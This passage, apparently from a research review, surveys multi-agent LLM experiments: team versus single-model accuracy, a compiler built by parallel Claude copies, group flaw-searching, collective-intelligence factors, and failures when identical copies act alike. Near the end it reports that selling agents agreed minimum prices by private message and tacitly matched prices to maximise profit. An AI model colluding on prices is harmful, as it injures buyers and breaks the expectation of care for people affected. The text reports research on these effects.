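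*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this inequality to argue that a single instance should win if it has the same budget and makes perfect use of its context. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, because a message can help a model without adding information. For example, two large numbers fully determine their product, so a message containing the product adds no information in the inequality's sense, but it is still very useful to a model with few tokens left for the multiplication. The inequality also doesn't apply when copies gather information that the single instance never sees, for example by reading other documents.

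Tran and Kiela's experiment, mentioned in the previous section, used questions that combine several facts. One might ask for the birthplace of a certain film's director, and the hardest set required four such steps. They limited thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and divided the limit among the members of a team. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

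| Limit on thinking tokens | One instance | Copies doing steps in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither a single instance nor a team could reason usefully. At 1,000, the single instance was ahead of every kind of team. At 10,000, debate and judged answers had nearly caught up in accuracy, so the reasons to prefer a single instance at that level are its simplicity and lower token use. Dividing the question into steps, the design closest to a division of labour, was still about 4 points behind.

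Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was a notable exception. With it, debate beat the standard single instance by 3 to 5 points on the harder questions at every limit from 500 tokens up. But the teams probably did more thinking under the same limit, because Gemini models often stopped thinking long before reaching it and a team makes several calls. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the related Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 visible thinking tokens per question when working alone and about 530 as a team working in steps. Asking a single instance of 2.5 Pro to consider different readings of the question before answering closed much of the gap.

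On the harder questions at the 1,000-token limit, a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 124 questions that the team working in steps got wrong, and the reverse was true for 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things in its reasoning. Sometimes this turned up an answer that the single copy missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 cases the team wrote down the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer.

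Tran and Kiela also tested the case where a model can't make good use of its context, by giving damaged text to Qwen3-30B, an open model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single instance still did better. At 70%, the team working in steps was clearly better. Hiding tokens behind a mask symbol had a similar effect, but deleting them did not, and adding irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead. Users will rarely give a model text that is mostly random, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for using teams in practice.

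### A compiler, a search for flaws and a game

These experiments used tasks that one instance could finish alone. The case for dividing work is stronger for larger projects, but these rarely include a fair comparison with a single instance.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The output alone would fill a one-million-token context 140 times. Their 100,000-line compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

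The team had no manager. Each copy claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. After finishing a task, a copy merged its work with the other copies' work. A new session with an empty context then took its place, relying on notes that earlier sessions had left. A few copies had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

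This worked well as long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each copy could fix a different one. Then the team started to compile the Linux kernel, a single task that passes or fails as a whole. All 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra copies didn't help. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the team's compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the result failed, the team's compiler had mishandled at least one of the selected files, and further tests could narrow down which. Different copies could then work on different bugs. In terms of Amdahl's law, the test raised p, the share of the job that copies can split, without changing the job itself.

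The compiler depends on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end of development, new features often broke old ones. Still, Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

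Carlini didn't run a single copy for comparison. Since every session began with an empty context and relied on files for information about the project, running the 2,000 sessions one after another might have produced a similar compiler. That would have taken at most 16 times as long, or about 32 weeks. The project is strong evidence that copies can share a large job over a long time, but using a team may mostly have made the work faster.

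Anthropic compared two ways of having copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In the usual method, each copy searched its own assigned section of code without contact with the others. These copies found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. In the other method, 45 copies shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate copy decided which flaws were real and new. The 45 copies found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens.

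That is about 310,000 tokens per flaw for the separate copies and 100,000 for the group. But the separate copies were told to search the central parts of the code, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside those parts. Within them, Anthropic judged that the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easy to find, which separate copies could also be given. The group's members also built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, and the experiment can't show how much this contributed.

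The group found 254 flaws that the separate copies missed, while the separate copies found only nine that the group missed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the separate copies added little to what the group found.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because a copy that overlooks one doesn't spoil the other copies' work. In Anthropic's other, harder test, groups of 10 to 80 copies had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, and their controls were incomprehensible. Giving the copies defined roles, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference.

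The groups did differ in how they worked together. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which become part of it once someone merges them. With 80 copies, groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, and the share merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. No group made good games, so smooth cooperation was not enough. Copies can also obstruct each other when their instructions conflict, as described in the section on copies that act alike.

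### Do vast numbers of copies add up to greater intelligence?

Some researchers expect very large numbers of cooperating AI agents to achieve what no single agent could, much as companies and states do things that no individual can do or fully control. Agents could also organise themselves more freely than people can. An agent with a difficult problem can start copies of itself, give each one part of the problem and merge the results, and each copy can divide its own part in the same way.

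The strongest evidence for this view is that some jobs really do exceed one context or one person's patience. Amdahl's law is also less discouraging than it seems, because it holds the size of the job fixed. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a team of N copies spends a fraction p of its time working in parallel and the rest on sequential steps, one copy would need

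(1 − p) + pN

times as long to do the same work. For 100 copies and a p of 90%, that is about 90 times as long. The search for security flaws was a job of this kind, since there was always more code to examine and the group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. Large numbers can also turn up rare ideas, as in the work related to the Riemann hypothesis described earlier.

Others doubt that adding more copies produces something smarter. In the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme calls the comparison with humanity hollow, because groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. The experiments on copies partly support Holme. Copies lack the differences in training and experience that members of a human organisation have, and the discussions in the previous section often did no better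 than a vote. But those experiments involved small groups on short tasks, and the game-building test shows that newer models cooperate quite differently from models released a few months earlier.

The simulation argument suggests a middle position. If one instance with enough time and memory can do whatever a team of copies does, then the team can do only what its model could do by running for longer. A thousand copies working for a day might match one instance working for almost three years. The copies don't have a better model, but most people would consider the time saved important, especially if the single instance would lose track of its work long before the three years were over.

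The dispute matters most for AI research itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and progress keeps accelerating. Copies of a model could contribute by doing research that leads to a model with better weights than their own. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) recounts that the writer Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest essay on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that such an explosion is not imminent. Smith himself thinks the question gets too much attention in discussions of AI safety.

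How much extra copies could speed up such research depends on which steps they can split. Suppose a fifth of a project's time goes to training runs that must happen one after another, because each depends on the results of the last. Even a million copies could then finish the project at most five times faster. They could run many projects at once, as Gustafson's formula allows, but only if they had enough hardware for all the training runs. They could also raise this limit, as Carlini's new test did for the compiler, by finding a way to replace long training runs with shorter ones.

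## Whether groups have a general ability

The best way to organise copies seems to change with the task. In the tests of divided work, for example, teams with a coordinator did best of all in financial analysis and worst on command-line tasks. Psychologists have argued since 2010 about whether human groups perform more consistently across tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence, or g. The proposed equivalent for groups is the collective intelligence factor, or c. If teams of copies had a similar factor, an operator could try several ways of organising a team on a few short tasks and expect the best one to do well on other work.

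### How researchers look for a factor

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per group and one column per task. Researchers put all the tasks on the same scale and calculate the correlation between each pair. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between groups. This sum is the first factor. If every pair of n tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for this share of the total variance:

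(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The numerator also appears in the formula for effective team size, because both formulas come from the variance of a sum of correlated results. With five tasks, the share is 20% if the tasks are unrelated and 42% if the correlation between them is 0.28.

A large first factor means that groups good at one task tend to be good at the others, but it doesn't explain why. Their members might be smarter or more motivated, or might work together better.

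### The 2010 experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) introduced the idea of c in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In their first study, 40 groups of three people solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people.

In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next one for 18%. In the second study, the figures were 44% and 20%. The 43% is almost exactly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.28, so it isn't separate evidence, and 20 percentage points of it would be there even if the tasks were uncorrelated. But 43% is still well above the roughly 28% that Woolley and colleagues used as the threshold for a factor that random data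 could produce.

The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task in each study. It correlated at 0.52 with their results in a game of checkers against a computer in the first study, and at 0.28 with their results on an architectural design task in the second.

The most famous finding is about which groups had a high c. These are the correlations:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c |
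| --- | --- |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means a score on a test that asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it, which seems to explain most of the link between a group's general ability and its proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from only the groups whose members wore recording badges.

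These results are thin evidence that social skills matter more than intelligence in a group, though people often cite them for that claim. With fewer than 200 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 or more, so 0.26 and 0.15 are not reliably different. Averaging also tends to weaken the correlation for intelligence. High and low scores within a group partly cancel out, so groups differ less in average intelligence than individuals do, and a smaller spread usually means a weaker correlation. On the design task, intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with results when 63 people worked alone, while average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 for groups.

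### The dispute over replications

In 2017, Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) summarise their case in *g versus c*. Some pairs of tasks had correlations near or below zero. In simulations, most of the variation the tasks shared disappeared once the analysis separated out differences between individual members.

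Rowe and his co-authors take the second argument seriously but think Credé and Howardson rely too much on the first. They counted 171 correlations between group tasks in 12 studies, and 163 were positive. On average, the factor explained about 30% of the variance in a task, below the 50% that some statisticians recommend. However, an ordinary intelligence test that 85 students took individually also reached only 30%, so the same standard would count against g.

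Barlow and Dennis tested 86 groups that communicated online by text and found no general factor. Only half of the correlations between their tasks were positive. Their first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, close to Woolley and colleagues' 43%. But Barlow and Dennis used only three tasks, so their first factor would have accounted for at least 33% even if the tasks were unrelated.

Text chat alone probably doesn't explain this failure. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which the first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that used text. If scores on the eight tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for only about 13%, before allowing for chance. But with only 32 groups of one kind and 36 of the other, chance could have added a fair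 amount to that.

Bates and Gupta raised a different objection. In their three studies with 312 people, groups good at one task were good at others, but members' average intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Social sensitivity, equal turn-taking and the proportion of women had no significant link to group performance. The tasks in these studies were closer to ordinary intelligence tests than typing or planning a shopping trip are, which may be why members' intelligence mattered so much more.

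The strongest support for c comes from Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, who combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. The way groups worked together predicted c best, followed by members' individual skill and then by who was in the group. However, all 22 studies were the researchers' own, and only about half had been published. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that this left out other published studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

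The 2021 review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester covered 19 samples, of which seven were independent of Woolley's team. Every attempt by her team to reproduce the factor succeeded, and every independent attempt failed at least in part. The review also compared how well c and members' intelligence predict performance on a later task:

| Predictor of later group performance | Average correlation | 95% interval | Samples | Groups |
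| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective intelligence factor | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 8 | 857 |
| Members' average IQ | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | 5 | 366 |

The evidence for c is weaker than it looks, because the intervals overlap and seven of the eight samples in the first row came from Woolley's team. The correlation of 0.06 for members' intelligence is also surprisingly low, since three earlier meta-analyses of group performance found an average of 0.28. About 80% of the samples were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

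### One factor, two or three

More recent work suggests that whether groups have a general ability depends on the tasks. Graf-Drasch and colleagues separated well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one right answer, from ill-structured ones such as creative work and negotiation. A single factor fitted performance on the well-structured tasks, while performance on the others had several dimensions. In 2024, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted better than one even on tasks resembling intelligence tests. One factor resembled acquired knowledge and the other reasoning about new problems. Their study had only 29 groups, so it is weak evidence about the exact number of factors.

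Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave people the same kind of reasoning test alone and in pairs, which removes one source of confusion in earlier work. They expected individual intelligence and confidence, but not social sensitivity, to predict a pair's performance. The paper's full title gives the recipe as equal parts ability and confidence "plus a pinch of social sensitivity". Pairs working on problems with one right answer may need less social skill than a group of five in a negotiation.

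Woolley's team has also revised its theory. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) argue for three narrower factors under the general one: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their totals of 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups are identical to those in the 2021 meta-analysis, and two of the three authors worked on both papers. The 2025 paper is therefore a new analysis of what appear to be the same groups, not a replication. The critics also seem to have reused data, because the 29 groups in the 2024 study appear to be the ones that the 2021 meta-analysis included as Rowe's unpublished thesis.

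Human groups that are good at one task probably tend to be somewhat better at others, since most independent studies also found this. It is much less certain whether this general ability, called c, is more than the combined intelligence of the members.

### What carries over to copies

Teams of copies could distinguish the two explanations more clearly than human groups can. When teams are built on one model, their members all have the same underlying ability, so any difference between the teams must come from how the members work together, their contexts and tools, or chance.

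Chance alone can't produce a general factor. Suppose 100 teams use the same model, prompts, documents and combination rule, and start each task with empty contexts. Some will get lucky on the first task, but they are no more likely than the others to get lucky on the second, so the expected correlation between tasks is zero. Teams that keep notes would be an exception, because a good idea from one task could help with the next. Otherwise, c can only be a property of a team's design, meaning its number of copies, their instructions, who reads whose messages and how the team reaches a result.

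The human dispute leads to different predictions for such designs:

| Explanation of c in people | Prediction for different team designs using one model |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly how members work together | Designs that do well on some tasks do well on most |
| Mostly members' intelligence | Little or no common factor, but a large one when teams use different models |
| A factor only for well-structured tasks | A common factor for problems with one right answer, but not for open-ended work |
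| Skills specific to each task | The best design changes from task to task |

The second and fourth explanations predict almost the same result when all the teams use the same model. Telling them apart requires repeating the comparison with several models.

The factors that predicted c in people may not work the same way in copies. In a standard debate, every copy writes one message per round, so turn-taking is equal, yet debates often did no better than a vote. Perhaps equal turns in a human group are a sign that several people have something to contribute, rather than the reason the group succeeds. If so, equal turns should matter for copies only when they hold different facts, as in a hidden profile.

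There is some evidence that instructions can change how copies coordinate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes experiments by Riedl in which groups of agents received plain prompts, personas, or an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Agents given plain prompts did not align their actions much. Personas gave them more distinct roles, and the instruction to think about others also made those roles complement each other in pursuing the goal. Groups did better only when members both shared a goal and played different parts. This supports the idea that process matters, but it isn't evidence that one process helps with many kinds of task.

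### Attempts to measure it in AI groups

No published study seems to have given many teams built on one model a varied set of tasks and tested for a common factor. Several come close in one respect or another.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They posted three kinds of task from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents, and recorded the replies:

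| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A right answer on 0.19% of posts |
| School mathematics, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempted answers right |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies right |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 15.7% of the exam questions right. The comparison mostly reflects how rarely agents replied. Of the 35 questions that received comments, four had a correct answer in the comments. Alone, GPT-5.2 got five of the 35 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant. The mathematics result suggests that agents could combine information from others, but very few tried.

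The test is good evidence that putting millions of agents on one platform doesn't make them cooperate. It can't show whether c exists, because factor analysis requires scores from many groups and the test covered only one society. Li and colleagues also define collective intelligence differently, as a group doing better than its best member. Groups could fall short of their best members on every task and still have a common factor, as long as the same groups always came closest. The agents on MoltBook also didn't have to answer, unlike copies that software assigns to a job.

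Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, did compare many teams on several tasks. They had 41 open models play six cooperation games and then work in teams on four kinds of scientific data analysis. In one game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own effort. Everyone earns 10 if all choose 10, but if one player chooses 0, those who chose 10 each lose 10.

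Behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the scientific reports even after the analysis accounted for model size and benchmark scores. But the results don't point to a single cooperative ability. Models that made more effort in the game above wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete, and that scored lower for quality. Models that took less from a shared pool in another game did better on all three measures. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 3,473 experimental conditions as separate evidence, although game behaviour varies only among 41 models.

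More importantly, these comparisons are between different models, so differences in training could explain the results. The most useful comparison for copies kept the model the same and changed only the prompt. Asking agents to consider what others were thinking made them somewhat more cooperative in the games. In the scientific work, it made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality, so the improvement carried over only partly.

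*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as members of a team. Its benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking initiative and handling conflict. Each model worked with a scripted teammate that causes a problem and, in many tasks, with smaller models. A model's score counts only tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts, so that failures reflect poor teamwork more than a lack of ability.

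The published scores allow a rough check for a common factor. Across the 19 models, scores for taking initiative and sharing information correlate at 0.87, far higher than is usual between tasks in human groups. However, scores for sharing information and handling conflict correlate at −0.37. The conflict scores are low partly because the scoring rewards holding firm. Models that gave in still reached agreements worth 93% of the best possible total for the two sides.

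General capability explains much of the overall pattern, but models with nearly equal capability still differed by up to 11 points as teammates. The benchmark scores one model among fixed partners, so it measures something closer to a person's social skills than to a group's collective intelligence.

One result from the benchmark does hold the weights fixed. Giving six models more time to reason raised their average scores by 8.4 points for initiative and 6.9 for emotional intelligence, but lowered their average score for handling conflict. If the models had a general ability to cooperate, all three scores would be more likely to rise together.

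### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use one model in about 100 team designs that vary in size, instructions, how members communicate and how they combine their answers. A team of each design would attempt about ten tasks, ranging from proofs and software repair to negotiation and brainstorming. Researchers would look for a common factor in the scores, then check whether it predicts results on a held-out task.

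Copies have a great advantage over people here, because researchers can run the same team again with no memory of the first attempt. Suppose that a team's design accounts for a share h of the variance in a single run's score, and chance for the rest. In an average of k runs, the design's share is

kh / (1 + (k − 1)h).

If h is 20%, differences between designs account for 20% of the variation in scores from one run and 80% of the variation in averages over 16 runs. Chance reduces the observed correlation between two tasks to the same share of its true value. A true correlation of 0.5 between designs' underlying abilities would therefore appear as 0.10 with one run per task and 0.40 with 16. By the usual standards, detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes 782 designs and detecting one of 0.30 takes 84, so a hundred designs would be enough only if each were run repeatedly on each task.

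All designs would also need the same token budget. Otherwise, those that use more tokens might do better on every task, and the first factor would measure token use. Designs whose instructions often produce unusable answers would cause a similar problem, because failing at everything would make the tasks look related.

Repeating the experiment with other models would show whether the same designs still performed best. If they did, c would be a real property of how a team works, and operators could choose a design once and use it widely. If the ranking changed with each new model, operators would have to retest their designs after every upgrade.

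## What happens when copies act alike

When copies vote or search separately, one copy's mistake doesn't worsen another copy's answer. That changes when copies act in a shared world, because the result of an action can depend on how many others take it at the same time. A side street saves time for one driver avoiding traffic, but it jams if a thousand drivers take it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries that AI trading agents could similarly amplify market swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

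### Sensible choices that collide

Several of Anthropic's 2026 experiments with groups of Claude copies went wrong because the copies acted alike. In an early version of the game-building test, 30 copies started work at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work within a shared code project, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop", a good name if only one programmer uses it. In another test, copies had to make something impressive, and over half of them built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the copies could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

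The most extreme case was a job queue with limited capacity. The copies had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests help one copy if the others make few, but when every copy makes them, no copy gains and the system is flooded. Most of the requests were probably repeats, so the ratio overstates how much work went undone.

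Copies also did badly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Players can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds because a defector risks retaliation. Anthropic's copies could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a more varied group, some players would probably have kept cooperating.

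### Why matching is easier than differing

A short calculation from Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, explains part of the problem. Suppose that N copies with the same prompt each choose one of K options, without seeing the others' choices. They can all match with certainty, if the model always picks the same option. But the chance that they all differ is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

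When all K options are equally likely, the second copy avoids the first one's choice with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the highest possible chance that all the copies choose differently. Two copies that must split two tasks therefore succeed at most half the time, and five copies with five tasks at most 4% of the time. With 100 options, five copies could all differ 90% of the time, but only if they chose uniformly at random. The branch names suggest that they often don't, since there was practically no limit on the names available.

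A higher temperature makes copies differ more often, but it also makes them less reliable when they need to match. It is better to give them a difference they can use, such as a number that determines which task each copy takes. A label alone may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect balls that only one copy at a time could take. At temperature 0, the copies failed in every trial, even when one was called the "leader" and the other the "follower". The researchers then instructed copies to work out from the scene whether a target needed one agent or several, and to use their role to decide who did what. Copies given these instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time across the test environment, compared with 71.1% when copies tried to predict each other's moves.

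*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in one-round games. The copies were told that the other players used the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of a standard game-theoretic equilibrium. Most models did reasonably well when the copies had to choose the same option. When they had to choose different options, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies with identical prompts couldn't score that high, so Luna's copies presumably used their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, to choose differently. In games with four to six copies and three options, nearly all the open models scored below 0 on most types of game. The researchers left the two stronger commercial models out of these larger games because of the cost.

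### A warning that empties a road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested what happens when copies try to anticipate each other. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. If a share s of the drivers uses a road, the trip takes 20 + 80s minutes, so the average over both roads is

60 + 160 × (s − 1/2)².

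An even split between the two roads gives the shortest average trip, 60 minutes. Each day, the copies received a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. With the warning, about 96% of the copies took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. A copy on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the test.

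Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so they spread out. Older research on similar games, summarised in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), likewise found that even simple agents can keep use of a shared resource near capacity if their strategies are diverse.

The result depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning on, copies of GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But copies of the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts asked the copies to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

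Giving copies different messages helped. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when all the copies received plain travel times, 95 when all received the tip and warning, and 65 when five received the tip and warning and the other 15 received plain travel times.

### The naming game, round by round

Copies can also develop shared habits by interacting, including habits that no copy shows on its own. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. At each step, two randomly chosen agents from a group each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't.

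Each agent receives the rules, the two words in random order, and a record of its last five meetings that lists both players' words and the points. It has no information that it belongs to a group. The rules reward agreement between two players, so no agent has instructions to get the whole group to use one word.

An earlier study, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), makes it possible to play a few rounds by hand. It lists how often Llama 3.1 70B chooses the letter M over the letter Q after its first meeting:

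| Own word, partner's word | Chance of choosing M next |
| --- | --- |
| No meetings yet | 50.8% |
| M, M | 99.0% |
| Q, Q | 0.3% |
| Q, M | 95.1% |
| M, Q | 0.5% |

A copy almost always keeps a word that matched and otherwise adopts its partner's word. Here is a typical sequence with four copies:

1. A chooses Q and meets B, which chooses M. C and D meet, and both choose M.
2. A has switched to M and meets C, which has kept M, so they match. B has switched to Q and meets D, which has kept M, so they don't.
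3. A and C now choose M at least 99.9% of the time. B has failed with M and then with Q, and it returns to M 84.8% of the time. D has succeeded with M and then failed with it, and it chooses M only 15.9% of the time.

On average, about 3.0 of the four copies choose M in the third round. If the model treated both letters alike, swapping every M and Q in this story would lead 3.0 copies to choose Q. The published figures give only 2.5, mainly because a copy that failed first with Q and then with M returns to Q just 45.1% of the time. Groups of this model tend to settle on M because the model reacts to failure differently depending on the letter. Asking a single fresh copy to choose would not reveal this, because the model has no clear preference on its first move.

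### Why the size of the group matters

Flint and colleagues extended the game to four models and eleven pairs of socially meaningful words. They extracted the model's probabilities for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used them to simulate groups without running the model at every step. The largest groups had a million agents, according to Quadir's press release for City St George's, University of London. An earlier version of the paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), compares such probabilities with text the model generated. The two differed significantly for four of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce.

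Interaction strengthened some of the copies' preferences, created others and reversed others. Single copies of Llama leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 leaned further the same way. Single copies were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single copies preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups usually settled on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Single copies of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi chose "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama chose "his". The words had no context in this game, so these results are about how groups form conventions, not about the models' social attitudes.

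Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, the chance of settling on "African" was 59.9% for 3 copies, 72.0% for 10, 98.1% for 100 and, rounded to three digits, 100% for 1,000. A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a small but consistent bias in how the model reacts decides it.

Condorcet's formula shows how much the required group size can vary. If each copy independently favours a word with a probability of 60%, about 130 copies are enough for a majority to favour it 99% of the time. At 50.5%, it takes over 50,000. In the naming game, copies also influence each other, so the numbers are different. Two copies were enough to make the outcome certain when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but it took around 10,000 when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared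 only in groups of six or more. A test of one copy, or of one group size, can therefore miss the effect.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the random simulation with an equation for the share of agents that have each possible memory. A group in which everyone uses the same word usually stays that way, but if this state is unstable, a few deviations can grow until the group leaves it. For most word pairs, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable but a group that starts with empty memories drifts towards the favoured one. In one exception, large groups of Llama never fully agreed on "old" or "young", because neither agreement was stable.

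A few copies that keep using a different word can sometimes overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues found that overturning one took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the word. So for some models, a small number of copies with different instructions could change what all the others do.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents came to agree on a meaningless choice even without a reward. But the naming game is still very artificial, because every group uses a single model, any agent can meet any other, and the agents' only task is to match.

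### Matching prices without communication

Copies sometimes coordinate well, but in ways that harm others. Anthropic had three to eight copies sell the same product in a simulated market, each told to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

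In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured how profitable acting alike can be. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. A product costs 1.00 to make, and the competitive price is 1.33. The sellers' joint profit is highest when all four charge 2.05, which earns each of them 0.20 per round. One seller could cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.34, leaving the others with 0.08 each, so high prices last only if every seller passes up this gain.

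Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain over competitive profits, compared with 72% for copies of a small Gemini model and 24% for DeepSeek copies. Copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the most profitable level. These were all cheap models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

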